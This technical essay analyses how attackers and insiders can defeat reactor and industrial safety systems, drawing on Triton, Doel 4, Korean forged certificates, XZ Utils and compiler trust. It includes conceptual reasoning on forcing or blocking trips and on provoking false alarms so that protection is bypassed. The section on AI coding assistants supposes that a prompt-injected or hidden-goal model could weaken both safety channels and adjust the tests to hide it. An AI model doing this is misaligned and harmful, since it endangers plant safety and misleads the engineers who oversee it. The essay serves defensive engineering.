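- A Schneider manager thought the intrusion might have begun about two years before the August 2017 shutdown, according to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018).
- The head of Dragos dated it to 2014, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).
- Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, put at least a year between the intruders' arrival on the corporate network and their access to the safety system. But Tripwire attributes a very similar figure, nearly a year, to a second facility that the attackers entered, so the two cases may have become confused.

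Even the shortest of these periods gave the intruders months to study the equipment.

### How the safety system came within reach

Safety controllers are supposed to be isolated from the rest of a plant, but companies have reasons to connect them. Dragos notes that a shared network saves money on wiring and support and lets operators see safety readings on their normal screens. A shared network may also let anyone who gets into the plant network reach the safety controllers.

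Petro Rabigh's design was secure on paper, but a badly configured firewall let the intruders move from the office network into the plant network. There they reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key switch to prevent changes to its program during normal operation, but staff had left some switches in the position that allowed changes. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those controllers.

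The key switch is probably the most encouraging detail in the case. The intruders could not operate this simple physical barrier over the network, and it apparently worked wherever staff used it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a switch is in the programming position. It also recommends isolated safety networks, one-way links for any data that must leave them, and engineering workstations that never connect to anything else.

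Jeffries and colleagues add protection, such as relay logic and pressure relief valves, that does not depend on programmable controllers. A relief valve opens because the pressure pushes against it, and an intruder on the network cannot change that mechanism.

### Two shutdowns, and a wrong diagnosis

On 2 June 2017 Triton accidentally tripped one controller and stopped part of the refinery. Everything else seemed to be working normally, so the safety equipment looked faulty.

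Accounts of the investigation conflict. Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack, told a conference that Schneider had examined the controller and its logs and treated the trip as a mechanical problem. Schneider replied in a statement to Dark Reading that it had not been on site. It said the refinery had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that their memory had cleared when they lost power. The laboratory could only check whether the hardware worked, and it found no fault. But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the refinery.

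Whichever account is right, the operators restarted the refinery after seven days without finding the real cause, and the intruders kept their access for another two months. A Schneider manager later advised plants to isolate suspect equipment by disconnecting its cables instead of switching it off, because loss of power can destroy evidence.

On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started a shutdown because a comparison of the application code on their redundant processors had failed. It is slightly surprising that identical redundancy caught the botched change, since it would presumably have missed a clean change to all three processors. This time the investigators found Triton. The refinery was out of action for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

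The FBI credits the automatic shutdown and the discovery that followed with preventing the attack from having its full effect. But the shutdown happened only because Triton contained bugs, and Gutmanis said the company "got lucky". The case is therefore weak evidence that fail-safe design would expose a more competent attacker.

Detecting the intrusion could have depended less on luck. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of it that preceded the August shutdown, and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice. Several weeks after the shutdown, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had responded. A second attempt could have taken that response into account.

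### A shutdown may be the easier goal

The indictment alleges that the intruders wanted to be able to cause physical damage. In December 2017, before most of the facts were public, Dragos judged that an attack on safety controllers would most likely result in a plant shutdown. A shutdown is easier to cause than damage, because attackers need only make the safety system trip or change it noticeably enough that staff no longer trust it. To cause damage, they would need to know which protective action to remove and when the process would become dangerous without it, and they would have to get past any mechanical protection.

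Dragos may have been wrong about this group's aims, but its point about difficulty still holds. The attackers hoped to do damage, and they caused two shutdowns by accident.

Engineers generally design protection systems so that a channel votes to trip if it loses power or its sensor signal. This is sensible when wires break by accident, because the plant stops instead of running unprotected. But an adversary can therefore cause a vote to trip by interrupting a channel, without knowing how to falsify its readings convincingly.

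### Forcing a trip and blocking one

Suppose that a protection system has n channels and trips when at least k of them vote to do so. An adversary who wants to force a trip must control k channels. To block a trip, the adversary must leave fewer than k channels able to vote. If the adversary disables b channels, then:

n − b ≤ k − 1, so b ≥ n − k + 1

The table compares three common arrangements. The accident figures assume that channels fail independently, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting falsely during a given period and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to vote when needed.

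| Votes needed | Channels an adversary needs to force a trip | Channels an adversary needs to block a trip | False trip by accident | Failure to trip by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 in 1,000,000 | 4 in 1,000,000,000 |

Moving from 1-of-2 to 2-of-4 voting makes an accidental false trip over 300 times less likely, but an adversary needs only one more channel to force one. The two adversary columns always add to n + 1, so with a fixed number of channels, designers can make forced trips harder only by making blocked trips easier. Most designers would rightly protect against blocked trips first, which means forcing a trip takes fewer channels than blocking one.

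Maintenance changes these numbers. If technicians bypass one channel of a 2-of-4 system, the other three work as a 2-of-3 system, and an adversary needs to disable only two channels instead of three to block a trip. If they put the channel into its tripped state instead, as they had at South Texas before the false trip there, an adversary must disable all three remaining channels to block a trip, but one more vote is enough to force one.

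The count is also valid only if each channel takes separate work to compromise. Dark Reading reported that Triton copied itself from one controller to others within hours at Petro Rabigh. When one workstation can alter every channel, an adversary who controls it can force or block a trip under any of these voting rules.

### From false alarms to distrust

A forced trip at a reactor usually leaves the plant in a safe state. The greater danger may come later, if repeated false trips and alarms lead people to ignore or disable the protection.

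Suppose an alarm sounds four times a year, twice for a real problem and twice falsely. An adversary who adds four false alarms a year reduces the share of real ones from 50% to 25%. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none. Plant staff who behaved like the majority would ignore about three-quarters of the alarms after the adversary added the false ones. If they could not tell which alarms were real, they would ignore about three-quarters of the real ones too.

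Professionals with other sources of information seem to do better. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted more slowly. They could follow the aircraft themselves and often acted before the alert.

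False alarms are therefore probably most harmful when operators cannot check them against something independent. But operators can be misled even when they have such a check. At Petro Rabigh in June, the process was normal, and anyone who confirmed this had good reason to blame the safety controller. Staff needed to ask who might have altered the controller as well as whether the refinery was in danger.

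### From distrust to bypass

An automatic trip does not depend on the operators believing it, so distrust alone does not disable it. Someone has to bypass the channel, change its settings or switch it off. People have done this for ordinary reasons, sometimes with terrible results:

- The US Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately restricted a low-altitude warning system at Guam because of nuisance alarms. In 1997 a Korean Air jet crashed on approach to the island, killing 228 people, and American investigators listed the restriction as a contributing factor.
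- A technician from the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, testified that its general alarm had been set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking the crew.
- At Chernobyl in 1986, operators blocked the signal that would have tripped the reactor when both turbines stopped. False trips were not the reason: they wanted to be able to repeat a test.

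None of these cases involved an attacker, so they show that people will disable protection they find inconvenient, but not how reliably an adversary could make them do it. There seems to be no public case of someone causing false trips to get a safety system bypassed. An AI that helped diagnose faults could make such a plan easier, since it could both cause the trips and recommend the bypass.

The December 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid may be the closest known attempt to exploit the operators' response. When protective relays on a grid detect a fault such as a short circuit, they open breakers to disconnect the affected equipment, much as a protection system trips a reactor. The attackers opened breakers at a transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut off part of the city's power for about an hour.

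In *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019), the security analyst Joe Slowik argued that the blackout was meant to be only the first stage. The attackers' software also tried to disable protective relays. If it had worked, operators hurrying to restore power by hand could have reconnected unprotected equipment, and a later fault might have damaged it. This part failed because of errors in the software. Slowik inferred the plan from the code and the order of events, so it remains uncertain, but it is plausible because it needed operators only to restore power quickly, as they are trained to do.

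### What limits bypassing in nuclear plants

Rules at American nuclear plants make it hard to respond to false trips by disabling the protection. A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, limit how many protection channels may be out of service and for how long. If the operators exceed those limits, they must take a prescribed action, which may mean shutting down the reactor. The control room must also show when a protection channel is bypassed.

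Other rules draw attention to repeated trips. After the breaker failures at Salem in 1983, the NRC told plants to formally review every unplanned trip before restarting. Operators must normally report these trips to the NRC within four hours. More than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of reactor operation (a little under ten months) can bring additional NRC oversight.

An attacker who provoked a series of trips would therefore be more likely to keep an American reactor shut down, under growing scrutiny, than to make it run without protection. The shutdown would be expensive for the owner, but much safer than bypassing the protection.

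The rules still have a gap, because reviewers may accept a plausible technical cause, as investigators of the June shutdown at Petro Rabigh did. If several false trips seemed to come from a noisy sensor, engineers might apply to raise the trip limit or add a short delay before the channel votes. Either change could pass a proper review and reduce false trips from accidental noise, but it could also give an adversary more room to push the reactor into a dangerous condition before it tripped. Before weakening a trip setting, reviewers should at least establish that nobody could have produced the noise on purpose.

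### Spurious operation in the nuclear rules

The NRC's guidance on digital common-cause failure covers false actions as well as failures to act. Analysts treat a false action, or "spurious operation", as an initiating event (one that starts a disturbance) and check that the plant stays within the limits in its existing safety analysis. But the guidance assumes that the cause is a hidden design defect, as it does for failures to trip.

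This analysis matters more for equipment that, unlike the control rods, has no single safe position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that certain components may have more than one safe state, and asks reviewers to check that the rules for prioritising commands describe them all. For example, a valve may need to open in one accident to let cooling water in, and close in another to keep radioactive material from escaping. An adversary who controlled the valve would choose the wrong position for the circumstances, and designing it to fail open or fail closed cannot solve this problem.

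The guidance also covers bad alarms. If a common-cause failure in digital control-room alarms makes it harder for operators to act, analysts may assume that the operators fail, or recalculate the probability of human error. They could do the same for operators who have learned to distrust an alarm. In the imaginary plant with the portable pump, they would raise H, the chance that operators fail to get the pump working, above its original 1 in 10.

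A series of provoked trips differs from a single spurious trip mainly because the adversary controls how often the trips occur and when. Suppose an ordinary trip has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of leading to core damage, because the cooling that should follow might fail. A plant that trips once a year then has a 1 in 1,000,000 annual risk of core damage from trips. If an adversary forces an extra trip every month, the annual risk rises to 13 in 1,000,000. The added risk is twelve times the NRC's significance threshold for a digital common-cause failure.

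This example exaggerates the number of trips, since the plant would probably stay shut down long before the twelfth, but it may understate the danger of each one. An adversary who knew that one diesel generator was out for repair could force a trip while the plant had less backup cooling than usual.

### Trips at several plants

Safety analysts usually examine one plant at a time, but a forced trip also removes a large source of electricity from the grid. In continental Europe, grid operators keep enough reserve to cope with a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two or three large reactors. If an adversary tripped more capacity than that at once, automatic systems might disconnect customers, and in the worst case the grid could collapse.

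The tripped reactors would then lose outside power when they needed it to cool their fuel. This loss of power is event G in the imaginary plant's fault tree, where it had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring by accident. Simultaneous trips could make G much more likely at every plant in the region, and each plant that lost outside power would depend on its own diesel generators. The generators at different sites would still be separate, but the sites might have to compete for fuel deliveries, spare equipment and specialist help.

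The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada is somewhat reassuring, because it tripped nine American reactors and all of them shut down safely. But those reactors had no hostile software in their protection systems or generator controls, and nobody was trying to interfere with the recovery.

An adversary would also need access to several plants, and nuclear operators generally separate their protection systems from business networks much better than Petro Rabigh did. The U.S. Department of Justice says hackers from a Russian intelligence service compromised the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas during a campaign between 2014 and 2017, but that network was not directly connected to the control equipment.

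Attackers are already targeting many sites in less protected industries. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reported an August warning from the National Security Agency and other US agencies about attacks on industrial controllers. In December, Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (2026) described a group that had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The group targets water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain through controllers exposed to the internet, and now attacks equipment from several manufacturers. A reactor's trip system should not be reachable from the internet, but plants that buy the same safety controllers or use the same maintenance contractor may share a less obvious route in.

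## Doel 4, South Korea's forged certificates and XZ Utils: crews, suppliers and tools that channels share

One channel can be an analogue circuit and the other a computer, and both can still depend on the same technician, testing laboratory or programming tool. A diversity assessment mostly compares finished designs, so it can miss the people and tools that the channels share. An adversary who controls one of these may not need to attack the channels separately.

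### An open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, the Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp, Belgium, shut down automatically because its steam turbine had lost its lubricating oil. Someone had manually opened a valve designed for draining the oil quickly in a fire. About 65,000 litres drained away in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was unharmed.

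The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur also turned the sign on the valve so that it still showed "closed". The oil-level alarm worked, but Jan Bens, then head of the Belgian nuclear regulator, told members of parliament that the oil drained so fast that much of it was gone before the alarm sounded (Dierick 2015, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*).

The loss of oil severely damaged the 1,700-tonne turbine. The reactor came back on line on 19 December, after four and a half months, according to Energy Daily. Early reports put the repairs at €30 million. Galindo later gave a figure of more than €100 million in *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*, and BRF puts repairs and lost output together at nearly €140 million.

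Prosecutors considered terrorism as well as an employee with a grudge. Five years after the sabotage, they released a composite portrait and said the culprit must be an employee or subcontractor with access to the technical area. According to BRF, there were too many possible suspects because the plant's badge system did not properly tailor access to individual employees and the area had too few cameras. One member of parliament said about 60 people had access. The authorities closed the file in 2022 without identifying anyone.

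It is still disputed whether there were earlier sabotage attempts. Alex Polfliet, an energy expert who published a book about the case in 2024, says that someone had twice tried to sabotage pumps at the plant in the preceding weeks. Bens told parliament in December 2014 that a review of earlier unexplained events had so far found nothing worrying. In 2025 the regulator approved the safety plan for running the reactor until 2035, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor Doel 4 to continue operations until 2035*.

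The saboteur at Doel 4 disabled only one machine, so the incident was not a common-cause failure of safety channels. It is relevant here because the same access might have allowed one person to disable several channels. An electric pump and a steam-driven pump have little in common mechanically, but one person with the right badge can close a valve on each. The channels shared staff access, and the number at risk depended on how many rooms one badge opened.

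Bens noted that the prosecutors wanted to find the culprit, while the regulator wanted to prevent anyone from repeating the act. The regulator could therefore impose new measures and let the plant restart without knowing who had opened the valve.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that ran all 23 of South Korea's reactors, reported that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. The parts had gone into at least five reactors. Two of these, Yonggwang 5 and 6, shut down while workers replaced the parts, and the other three kept running while theirs were replaced.

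Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down two nuclear reactors* (2012) reports that the two closed reactors contained more than 5,000 of the parts, which cost $750,000 in total, or less than $150 each. The parts were not safety-critical, and the regulator later let both reactors restart.

A separate discovery in May 2013 was more serious. World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reported that investigators had found forged test results for safety-related control cable at four reactors. In an accident, this cable carries signals to the control room from systems such as cooling. A Korean testing institute had sent some of the testing to a Canadian one, which reported that some of the cable had failed. An employee of the Korean institute then altered the result.

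The regulator ordered two of the reactors to shut down. It kept a third, already closed for maintenance, out of service, and refused to let a newly built fourth start. Builders had installed the cable in two more nearly complete reactors. The investigation began after a tip-off, so the plants' own checks had apparently missed the forgery.

Engineers test such cable because insulation that works for years in a cool, dry building may fail in the heat and steam of an accident. Routine checks on a running plant would not reveal this weakness. The accident itself could make the cable fail in every channel that used it at the same time. Different electronics at either end would not prevent this, and separate routes would not either if the steam reached all of them.

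By the time the government announced 100 indictments, investigators had found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents for 20 reactors (about 1.3%) and 2,010 among 218,000 for eight more units (about 0.9%), according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. A single certificate can cover a whole batch of parts, so these low percentages are a poor guide to how many channels were exposed. Those indicted included a former chief executive of KHNP.

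The 2012 case also shows a weakness in the usual advice to buy from several suppliers. KHNP had eight suppliers, but they all got their parts accepted by giving it false certificates. The parts all depended on KHNP's trust in certificates, which failed for deliveries spread over nine years.

The forgers presumably wanted money, but a saboteur could also use forged certificates to supply parts, and might choose ones that failed in more harmful ways. Discovering the forgeries was also disruptive. With the reactors closed, the government expected about 77,000 megawatts of generating capacity that summer but demand of 79,000, and considered rolling blackouts.

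### A back door in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools that most Linux systems include. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project and became one of its maintainers, with the right to publish new versions. Two versions from early 2024 contained a hidden back door that targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

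Andres Freund, a programmer who wrote "I am *not* a security researcher," found the backdoor because logins on a test system were using too much processor time. Freund (2024) reported in the public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it. A tool for finding memory errors had also produced odd warnings. Freund at first suspected only the Debian version of Linux, then traced the problem to the XZ project itself.

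OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modification brought in a systemd library that depended on XZ. Someone who carefully reviewed the original OpenSSH code would have had no reason to look at XZ, a compression tool.

The affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Linux Compatible listed security notices from Debian's testing branch, Gentoo, Arch, Kali and Fedora, including Fedora 40, which was less than four weeks from release. If the back door had run a little faster, it might well have entered the stable versions of several distributions.

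A designer who had paired Debian with Fedora for diversity would have gained little, since both took XZ Utils from the same maintainer. Pairing Linux with an unrelated operating system would have worked better, because the back door operated only on certain Linux systems. Reactor trip logic is unlikely to run on an ordinary Linux server, but engineers might use one to build that logic or store its settings. A compromised build server could affect every channel whose software passed through it.

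The repair reduced what the programs shared. In a later message in the same discussion, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Solar Designer (2024) reported that OpenSSH's developers had added their own code for sending status reports to systemd. The program no longer needed the systemd library for this, so a fault in XZ could no longer reach OpenSSH by that route.

### Compilers and diverse double-compiling

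A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a processor runs. Two teams might write quite different trip programs and then put both through the same compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading the source code might then reveal nothing. The argument relies on the fact that many compilers also translate their own source code:

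1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it translates the login program. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates its own source.
3. The attacker builds this altered compiler once and then restores the original source.
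4. From then on, the clean source produces an altered compiler, and that compiler produces an altered login program. Reading the source of either will not reveal the problem.

Trip logic would be a harder target than a login program, because the altered compiler must recognise the program it is meant to sabotage. That would be difficult for an attacker who had never seen either team's code, but not for one who had copies of both programs.

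David Wheeler's answer, in the dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), uses a second compiler as a check. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a compiler of different origin. T(s) means the program that results from translating s with T. The test goes as follows:

1. Translate s with A, and confirm that the result is identical to A. Thompson's altered compiler would pass this step as easily as an honest one.
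2. Translate s with T to get a new compiler, X = T(s). Its machine code will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as s specifies.
3. Translate s again, this time with X, to get Y = X(s).
4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, then A and X are two translations of the same source and should produce the same output from the same input:

Y = X(s) = A(s) = A

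If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not, Y will lack them and the comparison will fail. T can be slow or old, as long as it translates s correctly and does not contain a matching trap. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the method exposed the corruption.

This is a particularly good use of diversity against an adversary. The second compiler does not have to take over in an emergency, so engineers can run it for days on an isolated computer. An attacker can pass the test only by corrupting both compilers beforehand in matching ways.

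The method establishes that a compiler matches its source code, but someone still has to read the source to know that it is harmless. The compiler must also give the same output every time, and the computer that makes the comparison must be out of the attacker's reach. For industrial controllers, the manufacturer often supplies the only compiler and keeps its source secret, so the plant has to rely on the manufacturer to do the test.

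A related practice, in which several people build a program separately and compare the results, would not necessarily have exposed the XZ back door. Part of the back door was only in the packaged release, not in the public source repository. People who all built from that package in the usual way would have got matching results that all contained the back door.

### The same device in different equipment

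Machines that look different on a plant's drawings may contain the same small computer. For example, a motor controller for an electric pump and a voltage regulator for a diesel generator could come from different makers but contain the same supplier's digital timer. Preckshot's warning about shared chips and relabelled circuit boards also applies to these parts, which may now carry software that somebody can alter.

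Garcia gives an example of how this can happen unnoticed. A manufacturer adds software to a device for the first time but keeps the model number. A plant that replaces two old timers with what seems to be the same model could then introduce a shared software fault without changing a drawing. Garcia's framework calls for a review of any change that might affect common-cause failure, and it covers the software tools engineers use for design and maintenance.

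Calibration equipment can cause the same error in several channels even though it is not part of any of them. Suppose a reactor should trip at a pressure of 160 units, but the technicians' reference gauge reads 10 units low. If they adjust all four channels to match the gauge, the channels will agree with one another, but none will signal a trip until the true pressure reaches 170. An attacker could cause this error by tampering with the gauge, without touching the channels.

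A second gauge of a different make would reveal the error, unless the same laboratory had certified both. A plant could also keep one gauge that never leaves the site and compare the working gauges with it before each round of calibration. That takes little time, but the plant then has to guard the stored gauge.

### AI coding assistants as a shared tool

An AI coding assistant can be used in more steps than a compiler or a gauge. Makers of industrial controllers already sell such tools. Since 2024, Siemens, whose controllers ran the cascades at Natanz, has offered one that writes and explains control code. Publicly known uses at nuclear plants are more modest. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has used AI to search its documents.

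There seems to be no public account of a reactor protection system running AI-written code. This is only weak evidence that nobody is using AI for this work, because suppliers rarely publish how they wrote a program, and an engineer might use an AI assistant for a test script without recording it.

The danger is greatest if one model helps to write, test and review the same program. Suppose that a requirement is ambiguous, and that any reader has a 1 in 50 chance of misreading it in one particular dangerous way. If three people who err independently write, test and review the program, the chance that all three misread it is:

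0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000

If one model does all three jobs and always reads the requirement the same way, the chance remains 1 in 50. The model writes the wrong program, writes a test that expects the wrong answer, and approves both. If it also works on the backup, the mistake can reach both channels. The real figure would probably fall between these extremes, since models sometimes catch their own errors on a second reading and people often share misunderstandings, as they did in the 1986 experiment.

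An adversary who tampered with the model, or planted instructions in documents it reads, might use the same access to weaken both channels and adjust the tests so that nobody noticed. A model with a hidden aim of its own could do the same. The changes to the two programs need not resemble each other, so a search for identical code would not find them.

Thompson's argument applies only partly to coding assistants. They usually produce source code, which people can read, whereas the altered compiler hid its changes in machine code. This helps the defender, but the advantage shrinks as the model writes more code than anyone has time to read, and it disappears if reviewers rely on the same model to explain the code.

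Wheeler's test, however, has no direct equivalent. Two honest models given the same specification will write different programs, so a difference between them proves nothing. Engineers can compare only how the programs behave, on inputs that somebody has to choose. A second model is also a less independent check than it may appear, because models from different companies often made the same mistake in the repeat of the 1986 experiment.

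A stricter rule would keep the model entirely out of one channel. The backup's engineers would write and review their program without it, and people would derive the acceptance tests for both channels directly from the plant's requirements. The work would be slower, and managers would have trouble enforcing the rule if the model were built into the programming software. Following the rule would still be easier than proving that the model had done nothing wrong in either channel.

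### What separation costs

Giving each channel its own crew limits what one technician can alter. It also requires more trained people, and each crew sees less of the equipment, so it may be worse at noticing when something is odd. The separation is weaker than it looks if both crews work for one contractor, follow one written procedure or use the same laptop.

A two-person rule is redundancy applied to people. If 1 employee in 1,000 were willing to commit sabotage and a plant paired its staff at random, only about 1 pair in 1,000,000 would consist of two saboteurs. Two people who plan sabotage together will try to get the same shift, so that figure does not apply to them.

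After the Doel sabotage, Belgium extended its two-person rule from certain sensitive operations to all of them. Bens told parliament that this exposed the staff involved to more radiation, and that the regulator would have to decide which operations still justified it. Sending two people to do a one-person job in a radioactive area roughly doubles the total dose.

The regulator also required more cameras, a revised badge system and extra checks that safety equipment was in the correct configuration, according to World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward*. Such checks could find a backup pump that someone had secretly disabled, if the inspectors looked at the valve itself and not just its sign, but they would be too slow to protect a turbine that loses its oil in 37 minutes. Background checks are even slower. Belgian staff went through one every five years, and Bens acknowledged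 that this could miss someone who became a threat in between.

Staggered maintenance gives the defenders time. If technicians calibrate one of four channels every six months, a saboteur among them who needs to disable three channels must wait a year between the first and the third. After each visit, the plant can compare the new settings with those of the channels that nobody has touched. The saboteur could keep each change within the permitted disagreement between channels, but that would at least limit the harm. Staggering also requires more separate visits, and the other three channels are easier to defeat while one is bypassed for work.

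For suppliers, the benefit and the cost are both easy to calculate. Suppose that each supplier has a 1 in 100 chance of delivering compromised equipment, and that a plant needs two votes from four channels to trip:

| Arrangement | At least one channel compromised | Enough channels compromised to block a trip |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all four channels | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Four independent suppliers | About 4 in 100 | About 4 in 1,000,000 |

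With four suppliers, the plant is four times as likely to have a bad channel, but far less likely to lose the trip. It also has to qualify four products, train people on them and stock four sets of spare parts. The lower risk of losing the trip depends on the suppliers being independent. If the plant accepts all their products on paperwork alone, as KHNP apparently did, then all four rely on the same check, which a forger can defeat. Testing a random sample from each delivery, at a laboratory the supplier does not choose, would protect the plant more than adding a fifth supplier.

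None of this works unless the plant knows what its channels contain. A component inventory lists the parts and software inside each piece of equipment, including those that arrive indirectly, as XZ did in OpenSSH. Within minutes of Freund's message, an operator could have used an inventory to identify which machines to disconnect. The inventory would not have revealed the XZ back door itself, because the entry would have named a familiar component from its usual source. It has to record software versions as well as model numbers, or it will miss the kind of revision that Garcia describes. Because it shows which components appear in several channels, it would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so the plant should store it where the people and tools it lists cannot reach it.

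## The non-computerised backup of the UK EPR

Engineers can keep a compromised compiler or coding assistant out of a safety channel by building that channel without software. The UK EPR, the French-designed reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, has such a backup. British regulators suggested it because they doubted the reliability figures for the reactor's computers. They now also value it as a defence against cyber attack.

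### Two computer systems with a common origin

The electricity company EDF and the reactor manufacturer AREVA submitted the UK EPR for Britain's Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site. The main protection system ran on Teleperm XS, a family of digital hardware and software. A second system, the Safety Automation System, could also trip the reactor and start safety equipment. It ran on another family, SPPA-T2000, as did the ordinary plant controls and the operators' screens.

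The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* sets out the concerns of the agency's Nuclear Directorate, the forerunner of ONR. One company had originally developed both families. The systems were complex and heavily interconnected, and less important ones could write data to the protection system. Neither the main control room nor the backup shutdown station had displays or manual controls of Class 1, the highest of three safety classes. In April 2009 the directorate raised these problems as Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002, which could have prevented the design from gaining approval.

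They also objected to the reliability figures. EDF and AREVA claimed that Teleperm XS would fail on 1 demand in 100,000 and SPPA-T2000 on 1 in 10,000, so both would fail together on 1 in a billion. Nuclear standards normally allowed no claim better than 1 in 10,000 for a computer-based system. At Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, the claim for a computer-based system and a hardware-based one failing together was 1 in 10 million for the most frequent faults.

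Testing gives some idea of why regulators set such a limit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes a plan to run 46,500 statistical tests on one of the protection system's four divisions, besides some 3,500 other tests. If the system fails each test independently with probability q, then:

P(it passes all n tests) = (1 − q)ⁿ

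If q = 1 in 10,000 and n = 46,500, the system has about a 1 in 100 chance of passing every test, so a clean run is good evidence that the true failure probability is lower. Equally good evidence for 1 in 100,000 would take ten times as many tests, and for 1 in a billion, more than four billion tests. A clean run also provides no evidence about software that someone alters afterwards.

EDF and AREVA could not simply lower their claims, because when they tried less demanding figures in their risk assessment, the estimated risk approached or exceeded the regulators' limits. Another system would have to make up the difference, and the regulators pointed out that the EPR at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland already had a hardware backup.

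### Lower claims and a third system

The designers agreed to four main changes:

- They would add a Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS) to protect the plant if both digital families failed.
- They would reduce the reliability claims for the computers.
- The protection system would send network data to less important systems but receive none from them.
- Operators would have Class 1 displays and manual controls.

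The table's revised figures for single systems come from EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the design's pre-construction safety report. The revised joint figures are the products of these, so they hold only if the systems fail independently.

| What fails on demand | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety Automation System (SPPA-T2000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
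| NCSS | Not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both computer systems | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All three systems | Not applicable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The joint figure for the whole design is thus one in a billion again, but each claim is now within the normal limits, and one of the three systems uses a different technology. ONR accepted that the designers could claim the three systems in combination, subject to further work.

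Adding the NCSS makes a bigger difference if an attacker has already disabled both computer systems. In the original design, the plant would then have had no automatic protection. With the NCSS, it still has a backup that should fail on about 1 demand in 1,000. That figure applies only if the attacker has not also reached the backup or something it depends on, and the backup can deal with the accident in question.

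### What the backup does and what it is made of

The NCSS can trip the reactor and the turbine, shut off the main feedwater and start the emergency feedwater. It can also take a few other automatic actions for particular accidents, such as stopping the reactor coolant pumps. Operators can then use a panel of mostly conventional switches and indicators to keep the plant stable until staff recover the computers.

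The backup has four divisions and acts when two of them agree. Its circuits come from AREVA TA's UNICORN platform and are built from simple parts such as transistors, transformers, logic gates and amplifiers. They use magnetic dynamic logic, in which a healthy circuit passes on a signal that keeps switching. A transformer transmits only changing signals, so if a component sticks in one state, the signal stops. This reveals the fault, and the next stage can treat the missing signal as a vote to trip.

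A different chapter of EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012) explains that in the last step, by contrast, the backup must send power to the trip breakers and switchgear to make them act. This helps avoid spurious trips, but a division that loses all its power can't function. Each division therefore has two uninterruptible supplies, one of alternating current and one of direct current. ONR still wanted an analysis of what would happen if power failed inside the NCSS.

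"Non-computerised" also needs some qualification. A computerised gateway collects status reports from the backup's circuits and sends them over a one-way link to the plant network. The safety panel includes some digital recorders and displays. None of these should affect whether the backup trips the reactor.

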